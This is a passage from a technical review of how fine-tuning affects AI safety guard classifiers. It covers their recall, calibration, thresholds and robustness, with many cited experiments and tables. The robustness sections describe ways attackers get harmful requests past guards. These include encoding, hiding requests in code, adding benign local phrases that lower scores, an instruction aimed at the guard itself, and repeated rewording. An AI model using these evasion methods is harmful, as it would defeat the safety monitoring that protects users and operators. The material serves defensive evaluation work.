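| Supervised, L4 | 63% | 15% | 41% | 74% | 58% |
| Reinforcement, L4 | 43% | 19% | 39% | 75% | 74% |
| Supervised, L5 | 41% | 19% | 41% | 73% | 84% |
| Reinforcement, L5 | 42% | 18% | 38% | 72% | 73% |

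An F1 of zero means the model caught no unsafe images, so its recall was also zero. After supervised training on L1, it labelled every image safe, including those that were unsafe under the policy it was given. The logistic guard trained only on safe messages gave the same result.

Reinforcement learning on L1 preserved most of the starting performance, but it raised accuracy on L1 itself only from 47% to 50%, or about three more correct images. The method may protect old abilities, or it may have changed this model less.

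Supervised training on the other policies did much less damage. Training on L5 raised F1 on L5 by 14 percentage points and lowered no other result by more than seven. Training on L4 lowered F1 on L5 by 12 points, but the untrained model had little ability on L5 to lose, since flagging every image would have scored 74%. The total collapse came from a training set with only one label, not from a strict or unusual policy as such. A plain sample of 10,000 messages from the bank would be close to L1, but it would contain about 100 harmful messages, which would still give the model some examples to flag.

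Piao and colleagues also tested QwenGuard, an existing image guard. Its F1 was 84.6% on the benchmark that goes with its training data and 43.6% on another benchmark, UnsafeBench. The untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 57.1% and 41.7% on the same benchmarks, so QwenGuard's training was associated with a large gain on its own benchmark and almost none on UnsafeBench. The 41-point gap between QwenGuard's scores is therefore not a measure of forgetting. When Piao and colleagues used reinforcement learning on the same training data, their model scored 71.8% and 62.4%.

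QwenGuard's average on UnsafeBench was similar to the untrained model's, but the two differed widely on individual harms. QwenGuard's F1 was higher on shocking images (74% versus 47%) and sexual ones (51% versus 36%), but lower on violence (50% versus 69%), spam (4% versus 23%), illegal activity, deception and political content.

QwenGuard also shows that a model can seem to have lost an ability when it has only stopped answering in the expected format. It scored 12% on BLINK, a set of multiple-choice questions about images, which is worse than guessing and well below the untrained model's 55%. In one example from Piao and colleagues, it responds to a multiple-choice question about cars with a safety assessment instead of a letter.

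### Guards trained on safety labels

Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) come closer to ordinary fine-tuning of an existing guard in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*. They combined nine safety datasets, relabelled them under one set of 15 harm categories, and trained several guards on about 20,600 of the conversations. F1 on test items from the same sources rose from 70% to 90% for Llama Guard 3 and from 80% to 91% for Qwen3Guard, both 8-billion-parameter models.

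Mo and colleagues kept two datasets, ToxicChat and OpenAI's moderation prompts, out of training. On these, the fine-tuned Llama Guard had an F1 of 66% and the fine-tuned Qwen3Guard only 37%. The paper does not give the base guards' scores there, so the results do not show directly how much of this weakness came from fine-tuning.

They do allow an upper limit on recall. Let *t* be the share of all test items that a guard correctly flags, and *e* its error rate. Then

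F1 = 2t / (2t + e), so t = F1 × e / (2 × (1 − F1))

The fine-tuned Qwen3Guard had an error rate of 18.6%, which gives t = 5.4%. The same calculation for ShieldGemma, Google's guard, gives 15.4%. At least 15.4% of the items must therefore be harmful, so Qwen3Guard's recall was at most 5.4 / 15.4, or 35%.

The base guard probably did better. Its F1 on ToxicChat was 69% to 83% in the Qwen team's tests, and Ming, Chen and colleagues measured 68% on OpenAI's prompts in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026). Mo and colleagues changed the labels, so their results are not strictly comparable with these, but a fall to 37% is large enough to suggest a real loss. If so, training on roughly equal numbers of harmful and safe examples does not guarantee that a guard keeps its recall on other data.

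In another experiment, Mo and colleagues trained Qwen3Guard on five groups of harms, one after another. It became worse at naming the correct category as they added groups. Training on one group at a time resembles fine-tuning on an operator's log that covers fraud but not self-harm. However, a guard can name the wrong category and still flag the message, so this decline does not necessarily mean that recall fell.

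Yang and colleagues did the opposite of Piao's one-label training, updating guards on about 50 harmful prompts at a time, each set disguised with one of ten attack techniques. They then tested the guards on 954 ordinary prompts, 640 of which were unsafe. Llama Guard 3 8B had a median F1 of 80%, the same score a guard would get by flagging every prompt.

Their own guard, with 137 million parameters, scored 85% after updates with a LoRA adapter. When they retrained all its weights instead, it caught every disguised prompt in the test sets, but its F1 on ordinary prompts was 80% for all ten techniques. One would expect this from a guard that had learned to flag nearly everything, which would have raised its recall but made it useless for the bank's customers.

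Ming and colleagues report the best evidence that repeated updates need not cause a loss. The security company Sangfor updated its 1.7-billion-parameter guard model six times in production, after new kinds of harmful message got through. The update that targeted requests for help with gambling raised recall on those requests from 43% to 99% and cut the false positive rate from 18% to 1.5%. Average F1 on six general benchmarks rose from 85.3% before the first update to 86.8% after the last.

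For each update, however, Sangfor started again from the underlying language model and trained on all the earlier data, about 200,000 examples, as well as the new messages. A bank that downloads Granite Guardian could not copy this procedure exactly because it does not have IBM's training data. *UniGuard* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) also reports almost no loss in a small Qwen3Guard, but its training cases came from several of the same sources as its tests.

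### The results side by side

The experiments use different measures, so the sizes of the changes can be compared only within a row of the table. If a study covers several tests, the F1 figures are averages unless the table gives a range.

| Study | Starting model | New training data | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | Granite Guardian 3.0 2B | 2,000 Alpaca instructions | Refusal of 20 harmful prompts | 85% | 0% |
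| Hossain and colleagues | Llama Guard 3 8B | The same | The same | 5% | 15% |
| Hossain and colleagues | WildGuard 7B | The same | The same | 35% | 5% |
| Piao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model | Images all labelled safe | F1 under four stricter policies | 21–71% | 0% (recall 0%) |
| Mo and colleagues | Qwen3Guard 8B | About 20,600 labelled conversations | F1 on two datasets kept out of training | Not reported | 37% (recall at most 35%) |
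| Mo and colleagues | Llama Guard 3 8B | The same | The same | Not reported | 66% |
| Yang and colleagues | Their own 137-million-parameter guard, with an adapter | About 50 harmful prompts per attack technique | F1 on ordinary prompts | About 85% | 85% |
| Ming and colleagues | Sangfor's 1.7B guard, retrained each time | All earlier data and six sets of new threats | F1 on six general benchmarks | 85.3% | 86.8% |
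| Pham and colleagues | Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 1,000 public safety cases, rewritten in several formats | F1 on eight prompt and response tests | 78.4% | 78.0% |

Even in the rows with almost no change, a guard could have completely stopped catching a rare type of harm. If a guard with 80% precision and recall stops catching a type of harm that makes up 0.7% of the harmful test items, its F1 falls by only about 0.35 percentage points, the same as the average change that Pham and colleagues measured. Suicide and self-harm accounted for about 0.6% of the prompts in the first Llama Guard's dataset, so on a test set with a similar mix, a guard could stop catching that category entirely with hardly any effect on its F1.

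## What happens to calibration and thresholds?

Fine-tuning changes a guard's scores, so a threshold that suited the base guard can flag far too few or far too many messages after fine-tuning. A new threshold can fix this only if the guard still generally scores harmful messages above harmless ones. Researchers have measured calibration in many base guards, but the fullest evidence on how training affects it comes from a Polish safety classifier that started as a general language model.

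### Base guards are already overconfident

A guard's scores are often a poor guide to how likely it is to be right, even before an operator changes anything. In 2024 tests by Liu and colleagues, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard were at least 90% confident in most of their predictions on WildGuardMix, a set of safe and unsafe prompts. Most of Llama Guard 3's mistakes there were unsafe prompts that it labelled safe. It missed 34.9% of the unsafe prompts (about 263) and flagged 4.4% of the safe ones (about 43).

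*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 existing guards on seven benchmarks. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested four guards on six benchmarks with about equal numbers of harmful and safe items. The table gives the average expected calibration error (ECE).

| Guard | Liu and colleagues, prompts only | Lek and colleagues | Hu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8 billion parameters) | 16.1% | 9.5% | 15.5% |
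| WildGuard (7 billion) | 14.4% | 10.9% | 9.2% |
| ShieldGemma (9 billion) | – | 11.9% | 17.8% |
| Llama Guard 4 (12 billion) | – | 12.7% | – |
| Qwen3Guard (8 billion) | – | 13.8% | – |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 (2 billion) | – | 25.8% | – |

Some of the lower figures from 2026 are for the same guards, so they don't show that guards have improved. On the same benchmark, ToxicChat, Llama Guard 3 had an ECE of 14.5% in Liu and colleagues' test and 7.7% in Lek and colleagues'. The two groups may have computed the scores differently or used different versions of the dataset. An operator should therefore compare a customized guard with their own measurement of the base guard, not with a published figure.

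A guard can also rank messages well and still do badly at the usual threshold of 0.5. On ToxicChat, Qwen3Guard had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.90 but an F1 of 69%. Lek and colleagues' own guard had a smaller area, 0.85, but a higher F1, 78%. Qwen3Guard's loose mode had done much better on the same dataset, so much of its low F1 was due to the threshold.

Hu also measured ECE separately for harmful and safe items. Llama 3.1 8B, a general language model, had an ECE of 3% on harmful items and 73% on safe ones, because it flagged 85% of the safe items. OLMo 2 7B, another general model, had one of the lowest overall ECEs but missed 54% of the harmful items.

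### Three ways to rescale scores

Temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression correct a guard's scores without changing its weights. They work on the log-odds *z*, which for a generative guard is the raw output for "unsafe" minus the raw output for "safe". The uncorrected score is 1 / (1 + e^−z). The operator fits the correction on labelled messages that were not in the training data.

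| Method | What it does to the score | Effect on the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Replaces z with z / T | None |
| Platt scaling | Replaces z with az + b | None if a is positive |
| Isotonic regression | Replaces the score with a step function that never falls | Can create ties |

In temperature scaling, the operator chooses the temperature T that makes the correct labels most probable. With T = 2, a score of 0.95 becomes 0.81 and a score of 0.05 becomes 0.19, so an overconfident guard becomes less confident. A score of 0.5 does not change, so temperature scaling changes no verdicts when the threshold is 0.5.

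Platt scaling can change which messages the guard flags, because the offset b raises or lowers every message's log-odds. With a slope a of 1 and an offset b of 2, a score of 0.20 becomes 0.65, and the guard now flags that message.

Isotonic regression sorts the messages by score and fits a step function that never decreases to the share that are harmful. Suppose four equal groups, from lowest score to highest, are 5%, 20%, 15% and 60% harmful. The share falls between the second group and the third, so the method merges those two and gives both a calibrated score of 17.5%.

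If a guard gives each message a single score, none of these methods can move a harmful message above a safe one that outranks it. (Platt scaling with a negative a would reverse the entire order, which would help only if the guard ranked messages worse than chance.) If a guard has a separate score for each harm, using a different temperature for each can change the order. For example, a fraud message with z = 2 ranks above a self-harm message with z = 1.5. With a temperature of 2 for fraud and 0.5 for self-harm, the values become 1 and 3, and the order reverses.

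Hu fitted one temperature to each of six general language models and cut their ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6. The guards in Liu and colleagues' tests gained less. A temperature fitted on XSTest, a separate set of 450 prompts, lowered Llama Guard 3's ECE on WildGuardMix prompts only from 20.5% to 20.4%. A temperature fitted on 100 examples from WildGuardMix's training data lowered it to 16.4%. Much of the error probably remained because most of Llama Guard 3's mistakes were harmful prompts it judged safe. A temperature can make a guard less sure that a message is safe, but it cannot move the score past 0.5.

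Liu and colleagues also tested contextual calibration, which needs no labelled data. It runs the guard on an empty message, treats the output as the guard's bias, and divides each label's probability by that label's probability for the empty message. Llama Guard 3 assigns a single space a 90.5% probability of being safe, so the correction raises an "unsafe" score of 0.10 to 0.51. Contextual calibration lowered the guard's average ECE on prompts from 16.1% to 15.4% but raised it on responses from 24.0% to 30.6%.

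Some guards' scores are too extreme to adjust. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) examines a guard for images and text that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and 99.8% of its scores were at zero or one. At a false positive rate of 1%, it kept only about a tenth of its recall. A guard that gave only a label had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.3%, and scaling its scores with a single temperature reduced this to 1.5%.

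### Why the old threshold no longer fits

A threshold applies only to the scores of the guard it was set for. Suppose the bank uses a threshold of 0.5 with the base guard, and fine-tuning on mostly safe traffic lowers every message's log-odds by 4.6, as in the logistic example. A message that scored 0.5 now scores 0.01, so the bank would have to lower the threshold to 0.01 to get the same verdicts. If it keeps 0.5, the fine-tuned guard flags only messages that the base guard scored above 0.99.

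Rebalancing the training data moves scores in the opposite direction. The bank might train on all 1,000 harmful messages but only 1,000 of the 99,000 safe ones, or count each harmful message 99 times. Either choice multiplies the predicted odds of harm by about 99. The prevalence correction can reverse this.

These shifts move all messages' scores by the same amount, so a new threshold corrects them. Fine-tuning can also move the scores for some harms more than others. In the earlier example with three features, the self-harm message's score fell from 0.73 to 0.12. The same training would raise the score of a harmless message that mentions someone else's account from 0.50 to 0.73. Any threshold low enough to catch the self-harm message now flags the harmless one too, and none of the three rescaling methods would change which of the two scores higher.

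Tests on other classifiers show that a threshold chosen for one model can work poorly for another. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026) compares six language models that decide when an assistant should offer a hint. The threshold that gave 2% false alarms varied more than threefold between the models, and one model's F1 fell 28 points when it used another's threshold.

The threshold can also fail when the classifier stays the same and only the messages change. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) tested how a detector that reads a language model's internal state transfers between 20 domains. The ranking carried over, with an AUC of at least 0.79 for all 380 pairs of domains. But a threshold set for a 5% false positive rate in one domain gave a median false positive rate of 7% in the others, and 26% to 31% at the 95th percentile. After Platt scaling, the detector's expected calibration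 error was 2.3% in its home domain and 15.6% elsewhere.

*Beyond AUROC* (2026) uses the term "calibration transfer" for a threshold's ability to keep the same false positive rate on different safe traffic, and warns that curated safe prompts can differ a lot from what real users type. Pham and colleagues found a similar problem in a guard trained without an added calibration loss. With a confidence threshold set so that the guard would decide at least 80% of cases, it decided only 34% to 42% on unfamiliar benchmarks.

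Fine-tuning can make calibration better or worse, and it is hard to predict which. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) found that it generally made the stated confidence of general-purpose language models less accurate. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) found that calibration could change considerably from one pass over the training data to the next. But *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports that training Llama Guard models to give consistent verdicts on reworded text cut their expected calibration error by 35% to 40% on one benchmark. The bank therefore has to measure calibration on the exact version it plans to use.

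*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019), which predates these guards, tested classifiers on inputs that differed more and more from their training data. Accuracy and calibration both got worse. Temperature scaling fitted on familiar data worked well on familiar inputs, but fell behind other methods, such as averaging several networks, as the inputs became less familiar.

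### A Polish classifier meets unfamiliar prompts

Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), of the Polish company Billennium, found the same problem in *Baszta*, a safety classifier that scores each text separately for hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm. They built it by fine-tuning HerBERT, a general Polish language model with 124 million parameters, on up to 26,248 texts. HerBERT had never been a guard, so the experiment shows how a newly trained classifier handles unfamiliar text, but not what an existing guard loses when it is fine-tuned.

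The unfamiliar text was Gadzi Język, a set of 520 harmful prompts in Polish. The prompts are instructions ("Devise a strategy..."), whereas most of the training texts were statements. The table shows results for an early version, Baszta 0.2.

| Category | Mean score of harmful texts, familiar data | Mean score of harmful texts, Gadzi Język | AUC, Gadzi Język |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.93 |
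| Self-harm | 0.81 | 0.27 | 0.94 |
| Crime | 0.83 | 0.19 | 0.72 |

The crime prompts had a mean score of 0.19, so a threshold of 0.5 would miss at least 62% of them. Górski and colleagues conclude that the problem is mainly calibration, not the ability to tell texts apart. That conclusion fits the results for sexual content and self-harm better than those for crime, where the ranking was also weaker. The AUC for crime is imprecise, because only 15 of the 520 prompts were not labelled as crime.

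Every prompt in Gadzi Język is harmful in some way, so the high AUCs don't measure how often harmful prompts score higher than safe messages, which is what an operator needs to know. The AUC for self-harm, for example, measures how often self-harm prompts score higher than prompts about other harms.

Górski and colleagues blame the low scores on focal loss, a training method that gives less weight to examples the classifier already gets right. But a later version they trained with a more ordinary loss did worse on the same prompts. The unfamiliar style was probably part of the cause, because adding 340 artificial crime prompts written as instructions raised the mean crime score from 0.19 toward 0.55.

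### Calibrators fitted on familiar text

Platt scaling and isotonic regression barely helped Baszta 0.2 when Górski and colleagues fitted them on familiar data. On Gadzi Język, macro F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for the five categories, was 0.18 with a threshold of 0.5 and 0.22 after either correction. Thresholds chosen on the test prompts themselves gave 0.60, which is optimistic but shows that the scores still held useful information.

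The corrections probably failed because they were fitted on familiar text. If few familiar texts that score 0.2 are harmful, the calibrator keeps that score low. But in Gadzi Język, 0.2 was a typical score for a harmful prompt.

Górski and colleagues had more success with a later version, Baszta 1.0. They fitted temperatures and thresholds on 172 of the Gadzi Język prompts and tested on the other 348. Macro F1 was 0.49 at a threshold of 0.5, 0.60 with a fitted threshold for each category, and 0.70 with fitted temperatures as well. They conclude that temperature scaling transfers to unfamiliar text and the other two methods do not. But they fitted the temperatures on unfamiliar prompts and the other two methods on familiar ones, so the difference in results reflects the fitting data more than the methods.

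It is also odd that the temperatures helped once each category had its own threshold. A temperature doesn't change the ranking within a category, so the right threshold alone could have produced the same verdicts. The reported thresholds are all multiples of 0.025, which suggests the search was too coarse to separate scores close to zero until a temperature spread them out. Chance may also have contributed, since the 95% confidence interval for the final figure runs from 0.49 to 0.80.

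### A threshold that flagged every safe message

The settings that gave Baszta 1.0 its best result on Gadzi Język would be useless in a real service. When Górski and colleagues tested them on ordinary safe text, the classifier flagged all of it as crime. They then fitted new temperatures and thresholds for the same classifier on half of a more balanced set of 4,522 texts (1,741 of them safe) and tested them on the other half.

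| Settings fitted on | Crime threshold | Safe texts flagged | Macro F1, balanced set | Macro F1, Gadzi Język |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gadzi Język | 0.025 | 100% | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Balanced set | 0.20 | 5.5% | 0.95 | 0.50 |

Because 97% of the Gadzi Język prompts are labelled as crime, flagging every prompt as crime gives an F1 of 98.5% in that category. The fitting procedure had almost no safe examples to penalise flagging everything. A typical safe text had log-odds of about −3.3 for crime, a score of 0.04. The fitted temperature of 4.3 raised that score to about 0.3, far above the threshold of 0.025.

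Fitting on the balanced set fixed the false alarms but reduced macro F1 on the adversarial prompts by 0.20. Górski and colleagues report only these two settings, so an intermediate setting might have offered a better compromise.

The false positive rate on new traffic is probably higher than 5.5%. The balanced set came from the same sources as the training data, which also contained 4.7% of the set's distinct texts. With the same thresholds, Baszta flagged 10% to 86% of the negative examples in four outside Polish benchmarks. The highest rate was on social media posts that moderators had left up, many of them profane, so some of those flags reflect a different standard for what is acceptable. Even at 5.5%, the bank would get about 5,400 false alarms per 100,000 messages, compared with 1,980 from its base guard.

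### Better validation scores, worse results elsewhere

Górski and colleagues also tried two common changes to Baszta 1.0's training. One gave extra weight to harmful examples, especially in the rarer categories. The other averaged the model's internal state over all the words in a text, instead of using a single summary token as the original did.

| Version | Macro F1, familiar data | Macro F1, Gadzi Język | ECE, Gadzi Język |
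|---|---|---|---|
| Baszta 1.0 | 0.911 | 0.699 | 9.2% |
| Extra weight on harmful examples | 0.914 | 0.656 | 13.3% |
| Average over all words | 0.914 | 0.606 | 10.9% |

Both changes slightly improved results on familiar data and worsened both measures on Gadzi Język. An operator choosing by score on familiar data would have picked the version with the lowest F1 on unfamiliar prompts.

The evidence that the changes themselves did harm is weaker. The differences on familiar data are under 0.003, and macro F1 on Gadzi Język is unreliable because some categories contain few prompts. On the four outside benchmarks, the extra weighting raised F1 on one, lowered it on two and made little difference on the last. It is safer to conclude that an operator can't use small gains on familiar data to predict how a classifier will perform on unfamiliar text.

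### What a local calibration set must contain

The bank needs a random sample of safe messages from its own traffic, because the false positive rate depends only on safe messages. With 10,000 messages, a 2% false positive rate would mean about 200 false alarms, enough to estimate the rate to within about 0.3 percentage points. With 100 messages, the estimate would rest on about two false alarms. The messages must not be in the training data, since a guard may be unusually confident about texts it was trained on.

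Recall depends only on the harmful messages, so the bank can collect these separately and in any proportion. It needs a group of messages for each type of harm it cares about, including those missing from its log, such as self-harm. If the guard catches 90 of 100 self-harm messages, the margin of error is about six percentage points, but with only ten messages, each one changes the measured recall by ten points. Baszta's results suggest that style matters as well as topic, so the examples should include direct instructions, questions and statements, written the way customers write.

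The 100 examples used to improve Llama Guard 3's temperature came from a dataset in which unsafe prompts are common. A random sample of 100 messages from the bank would contain about one harmful message, which is too few to fit a temperature. If the bank adds harmful examples, it has to correct for the true prevalence before it reads a score as a probability. If it changes its rules, it needs new labels, as in the experiment by Priye and colleagues.

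Once the bank has scored both groups of messages, it can use the safe ones to set the threshold at the highest false positive rate it can accept, then check recall separately for each harm. If recall on self-harm is too low at that threshold, recalibrating the overall score will not help, and the bank has to change the guard or its training.

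## What happens to robustness against rewording and attack?

Fine-tuning can make a guard more robust when the training data contains rewordings or attacks. Training on ordinary local traffic could make it less robust, because the guard may learn to treat the local way of writing as evidence of safety. Hardly anyone has measured a guard's robustness before and after training on local traffic. Most of the evidence comes from guards trained to resist particular attacks, and from other classifiers.

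Robustness covers three abilities. A guard is stable if its verdict stays the same when someone rewords a message without changing its meaning. It detects jailbreaks if it still flags a harmful request that an attacker has encoded, placed inside program code or wrapped in a story. It resists adaptive attackers if they still fail after seeing which messages it blocks and adjusting the next ones.

### Verdicts that change with the wording

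*Guarding the Meaning*, by Cristina Pinneri and Christos Louizos of Qualcomm, tested the stability of six base guards. A small language model answered prompts from ToxiGen, a hate speech dataset, and reworded each answer several times. The model then discarded rewordings it judged to have changed the meaning. The guards scored every remaining version.

The main measure is the label flip rate, the share of original answers for which at least one rewording gets the opposite verdict. Pinneri and Louizos grouped answers by each guard's safety score, its probability that an answer is safe, and calculated the flip rate separately for confidently unsafe answers (at most 0.25), confidently safe answers (at least 0.75) and those in between. The averages in the table weight the three groups equally. Accuracy is measured on BeaverTails, a set of responses with human safety labels, and "after" means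 after training for consistency.

| Guard | Flip rate, confidently unsafe answers | Average flip rate, before → after | Accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50% | 45% → 25% | 72.5% → 74.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 75% | 51% → 18% | 68.7% → 72.0% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 60% | 28% → 9% | 80.8% → 82.9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 36% | 28% → 15% | 79.9% → 79.8% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 39% | 30% → 16% | 47.7% → 49.1% |
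| ShieldGemma 2B | 53% | 35% → 7% | 48.0% → 49.1% |

Model size made little difference. The smaller guard in each family had a slightly higher average flip rate, but among confidently unsafe answers the smaller Granite Guardian was more stable than the larger one. Confidently safe answers flipped less than 1% of the time in all six guards.

The high flip rates for unsafe answers overstate the problem. An answer counts as flipped if even one of its rewordings changes the verdict, so if each of ten rewordings had an independent 5% chance of flipping, the flip rate would be 40%. Round figures such as 50%, 60% and 75% also suggest that these groups were small. Some rewordings also changed the meaning. When Pinneri and Louizos checked their judge against human ratings, only 64% of the sentence pairs it accepted were close enough in meaning. One listed rewording turns "Don't let anyone in" into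 "Prevent any unauthorized access", and those could reasonably get different verdicts.

### Training a guard to be consistent

Pinneri and Louizos then fine-tuned the guards using LoRA adapters and without human labels. For each set of rewordings, they computed one target score and penalised the guard for the average distance between its scores and that target.

Using the mean or median score as the target reduced flips but also lowered average accuracy, because the guards drifted toward rating everything safe, and a guard that does so never flips. The version in the table bases the target on how the scores are spread. If a few rewordings score as much safer than the rest, it sets the target near the less safe majority.

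The training cut the average flip rate by 58%. The reported accuracy gain of about 2.5% is relative to each guard's starting accuracy and amounts to 1.6 percentage points. The training also produced the 35% to 40% drop in Llama Guard's calibration error.

Pinneri and Louizos report that temperature scaling can also reduce flips, with ShieldGemma's flip rate for in-between answers falling from 50% to 3%. This drop doesn't mean that the guard became more stable, because temperature scaling changes no verdicts at a threshold of 0.5 and can only have moved answers between confidence groups.

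The benefits carried over only partly to styles that were not in the training data, such as legalese and pirate talk. Flips among confidently unsafe answers fell in all six guards. Among confidently safe answers they rose in three, including from 19% to 27% in the larger Granite Guardian. (Training also changes which answers fall into each group, so these comparisons are not exact.)

The bank could use this method alongside its own labels, but the experiment used reworded answers from an assistant, not customers' messages, and included no attempts to fool the guard.

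### How local wording becomes evidence of safety

Suppose 40% of the bank's safe messages contain the words "my card", but only 2% of its harmful messages do. If the words are independent of the guard's other features, a logistic guard trained on this traffic gives "my card" a weight of log(0.02 / 0.40) = −3.0. A fraud message that scores 0.88 without these words has log-odds of 2.0. Adding "my card" lowers the log-odds to −1.0 and the score to 0.27, so the message passes at a threshold of 0.5.

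The weight makes the guard more accurate on the bank's ordinary traffic. A base guard would be unlikely to learn it, because few of the developer's examples mention bank cards. But an attacker can easily exploit the weight by adding two words to any message.

Format can mislead a guard in the same way. If the only messages containing code in the bank's log are error reports from honest customers, fine-tuning teaches the guard to treat code as a sign of safety. But attackers also hide requests in code. OpenAI's early classifier learned a similar shortcut, associating the "#" sign with hate. Baszta gave low scores to harmful prompts written as instructions.

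Base guards already have trouble with disguised requests. Llama Guard caught 72% of 100 unsafe prompts in their plain form. When Yang and colleagues disguised the same prompts, it caught 50% of them inside a template of instructions, 20% inside program code, and 12% when encoded. A customized guard's catch rate therefore has less room to fall on some attacks than on plain requests.

### Few tests before and after customization

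No one appears to have published a test of a guard's resistance to disguised attacks before and after training on one service's ordinary traffic. In the closest experiment, Hossain and colleagues found that attacks on WildGuard succeeded more often after it was trained on harmless instructions, but they judged the text WildGuard wrote, not the labels it assigned.

General language models show a similar pattern. *Decomposed Trust* (2025) found that fine-tuning often made Llama 2 models more sensitive to adversarial text. On a test where jailbreaks try to distort a model's moral judgments, the 7-billion-parameter base model's error rate rose from 10% to 92% after training on mathematics. These models were trained to solve problems rather than label messages, so the size of the change is weak evidence of how much a guard would degrade.

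A guard for specialised fields can be robust. In *ExpGuard*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe a guard for finance, medicine and law that they built with KakaoBank, a South Korean bank. It outperformed WildGuard by up to 8.9% on prompts that hide harmful requests in technical language, such as a question about concealing the risk discounts ("haircuts") applied to assets. However, 65% of its 56,653 training examples came from general sources, including real jailbreaks, so it was not trained on local data alone.

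### Learning a new attack from a few examples

Operators can improve a guard quickly once they have seen an attack. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) gave early evidence of this in *Rapid Response*, where they fine-tuned Llama Guard 2 against six types of jailbreak. For each type, they took as few as one successful example and had a language model write up to 1,000 variations on it. They added an equal number of harmless chatbot queries, trained a LoRA adapter for one pass over the data, and reset the threshold to keep the refusal rate unchanged.

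With one example of each attack type, the success rate of new attacks of the same types fell by 99.6%. The success rate of modified versions of those attacks, such as ones with a different encoding or added misspellings, fell by 93.6%. Much of the reduction came from the generated variations. The average success rate across both tests was 12% without them and 1.3% with the full number of variations.

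These modified versions still used the six strategies that the guard had trained on. The benchmark also contains no plainly worded harmful requests, so Peng and colleagues could not test whether the guard had become worse at catching them. Refusals of harmless queries rose only slightly, but those queries came from the same dataset as the harmless training examples.

Yang and colleagues worked with the toll-road operator Transurban on a guard that triggers its own updates. It measures how far a prompt's internal representation lies from those of familiar safe and unsafe prompts, and flags distant prompts as possible attacks. In tests, it flagged 95.5% of the disguised jailbreak prompts, and 96.8% of the prompts it flagged were jailbreaks. However, its developers had used 17,176 other jailbreak prompts to train it to recognize unfamiliar text.

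After that, the guard needed a median of two single-prompt updates to reach its best detection rate on a new type of attack, compared with four for Llama Guard. Encoded prompts and those translated into Zulu took longer. In another test, one copy of the guard learned all ten attack types in sequence and caught every test prompt of each type. But the test covered each type only right after the guard had learned it, so it doesn't show whether the guard could still detect the earlier ones. A guard that flagged everything would also have scored perfectly.

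### Attacks unlike the examples

Quick updates help much less against an attack that works differently from anything in the training data. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) built a detector from a general 3-billion-parameter language model, using dated jailbreaks and harmless queries from ten months of 2023. When they trained it on only the first month, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

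Weekly retraining almost eliminated this decline, even when the detector labelled the new messages itself. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it missed 0.3% of jailbreaks over the whole period, compared with 4.2% without retraining. Self-labelling worked because the attacks changed slowly and the first month's human labels gave the detector a good starting point. With only one week of human labels, the retrained detector did slightly worse than one that was never retrained (97.5% recall versus 98.0%, at a false positive rate of 1%).

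Piet and colleagues then tried two kinds of automatically generated attack absent from the data. Among attacks that drew a harmful answer from the main model, the retrained detector caught only 10% of one kind and 14% of the other. A separate monitor caught 51% and 79%. It inserts other harmful requests into a suspicious message and checks whether the main model answers them, so it relies on an attack's effect rather than its appearance.

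Narrow training data doesn't always limit a defence this much. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) adjusts parts of the protected chat model. When the only harmful prompts in its training data were plainly worded, it rejected 96.4% of attacks on average, compared with 96.6% after training on three kinds of harmful prompt. A chat model may already represent a disguised request as harmful, in which case the defence only has to use that knowledge. It is unclear how much of this knowledge a guard keeps after customization.

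### Attackers who adapt

A persistent attacker can exploit even a small weakness. If a guard catches 90% of the wordings of a request and an attacker tries ten independent wordings, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. If the guard catches 80%, the chance is 89%. Real attempts are not independent, since a guard that recognises the underlying request will catch most versions of it, but retrying is more likely to work when the guard's verdicts change with the wording.

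None of these experiments let attackers study a customized guard and adapt to it. Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers don't know about the detector or don't try to evade it. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who learn how a guard updates might design attacks to exploit the process. They also got one type of attack past Llama Guard 2 by adding an instruction addressed to the guard, which followed it because it is itself a language model. A detection rate on a fixed set of attacks therefore overestimates how well a guard will do against someone who keeps trying.

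### When the model underneath changes

Some safety classifiers read another model's internal states instead of text, and they can fail when that model changes. This could affect a bank that trains a small classifier on its assistant's internal states and later updates the assistant, or one that trains a new output layer for a guard and then fine-tunes the rest of the guard. A guard that reads the text itself does not have this problem when the assistant changes.

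Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, simulated such updates. They trained logistic classifiers to detect toxic comments from the internal states of two Qwen models, froze the classifiers, and added random noise to the states of the test comments. At a noise level of 0.02, the AUC fell from 85% to 50%, no better than chance. Mean confidence fell by only 14%, from 0.85 to 0.73, so an operator watching average confidence could easily have missed the failure. Of the wrong verdicts, 72% had a confidence above 0.8.

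Sahoo and colleagues describe the simulated change as a rotation of about 1 degree, but their formula gives a rotation of about 31 degrees. It adds noise of 0.02 to each of 896 coordinates, for a total length of 0.02 × √896 = 0.6, and the original state has a length of 1.

Random noise also differs from a real update because it moves each message's state in a different direction, which scrambles the ranking. A real update changes one set of weights that processes all messages. If it moved every state by the same amount in the same direction, all the scores would shift together and the AUC would barely change. Sahoo and colleagues report a collapse even for this kind of shift, which is hard to reconcile with their formula. They acknowledge that real updates may behave differently.

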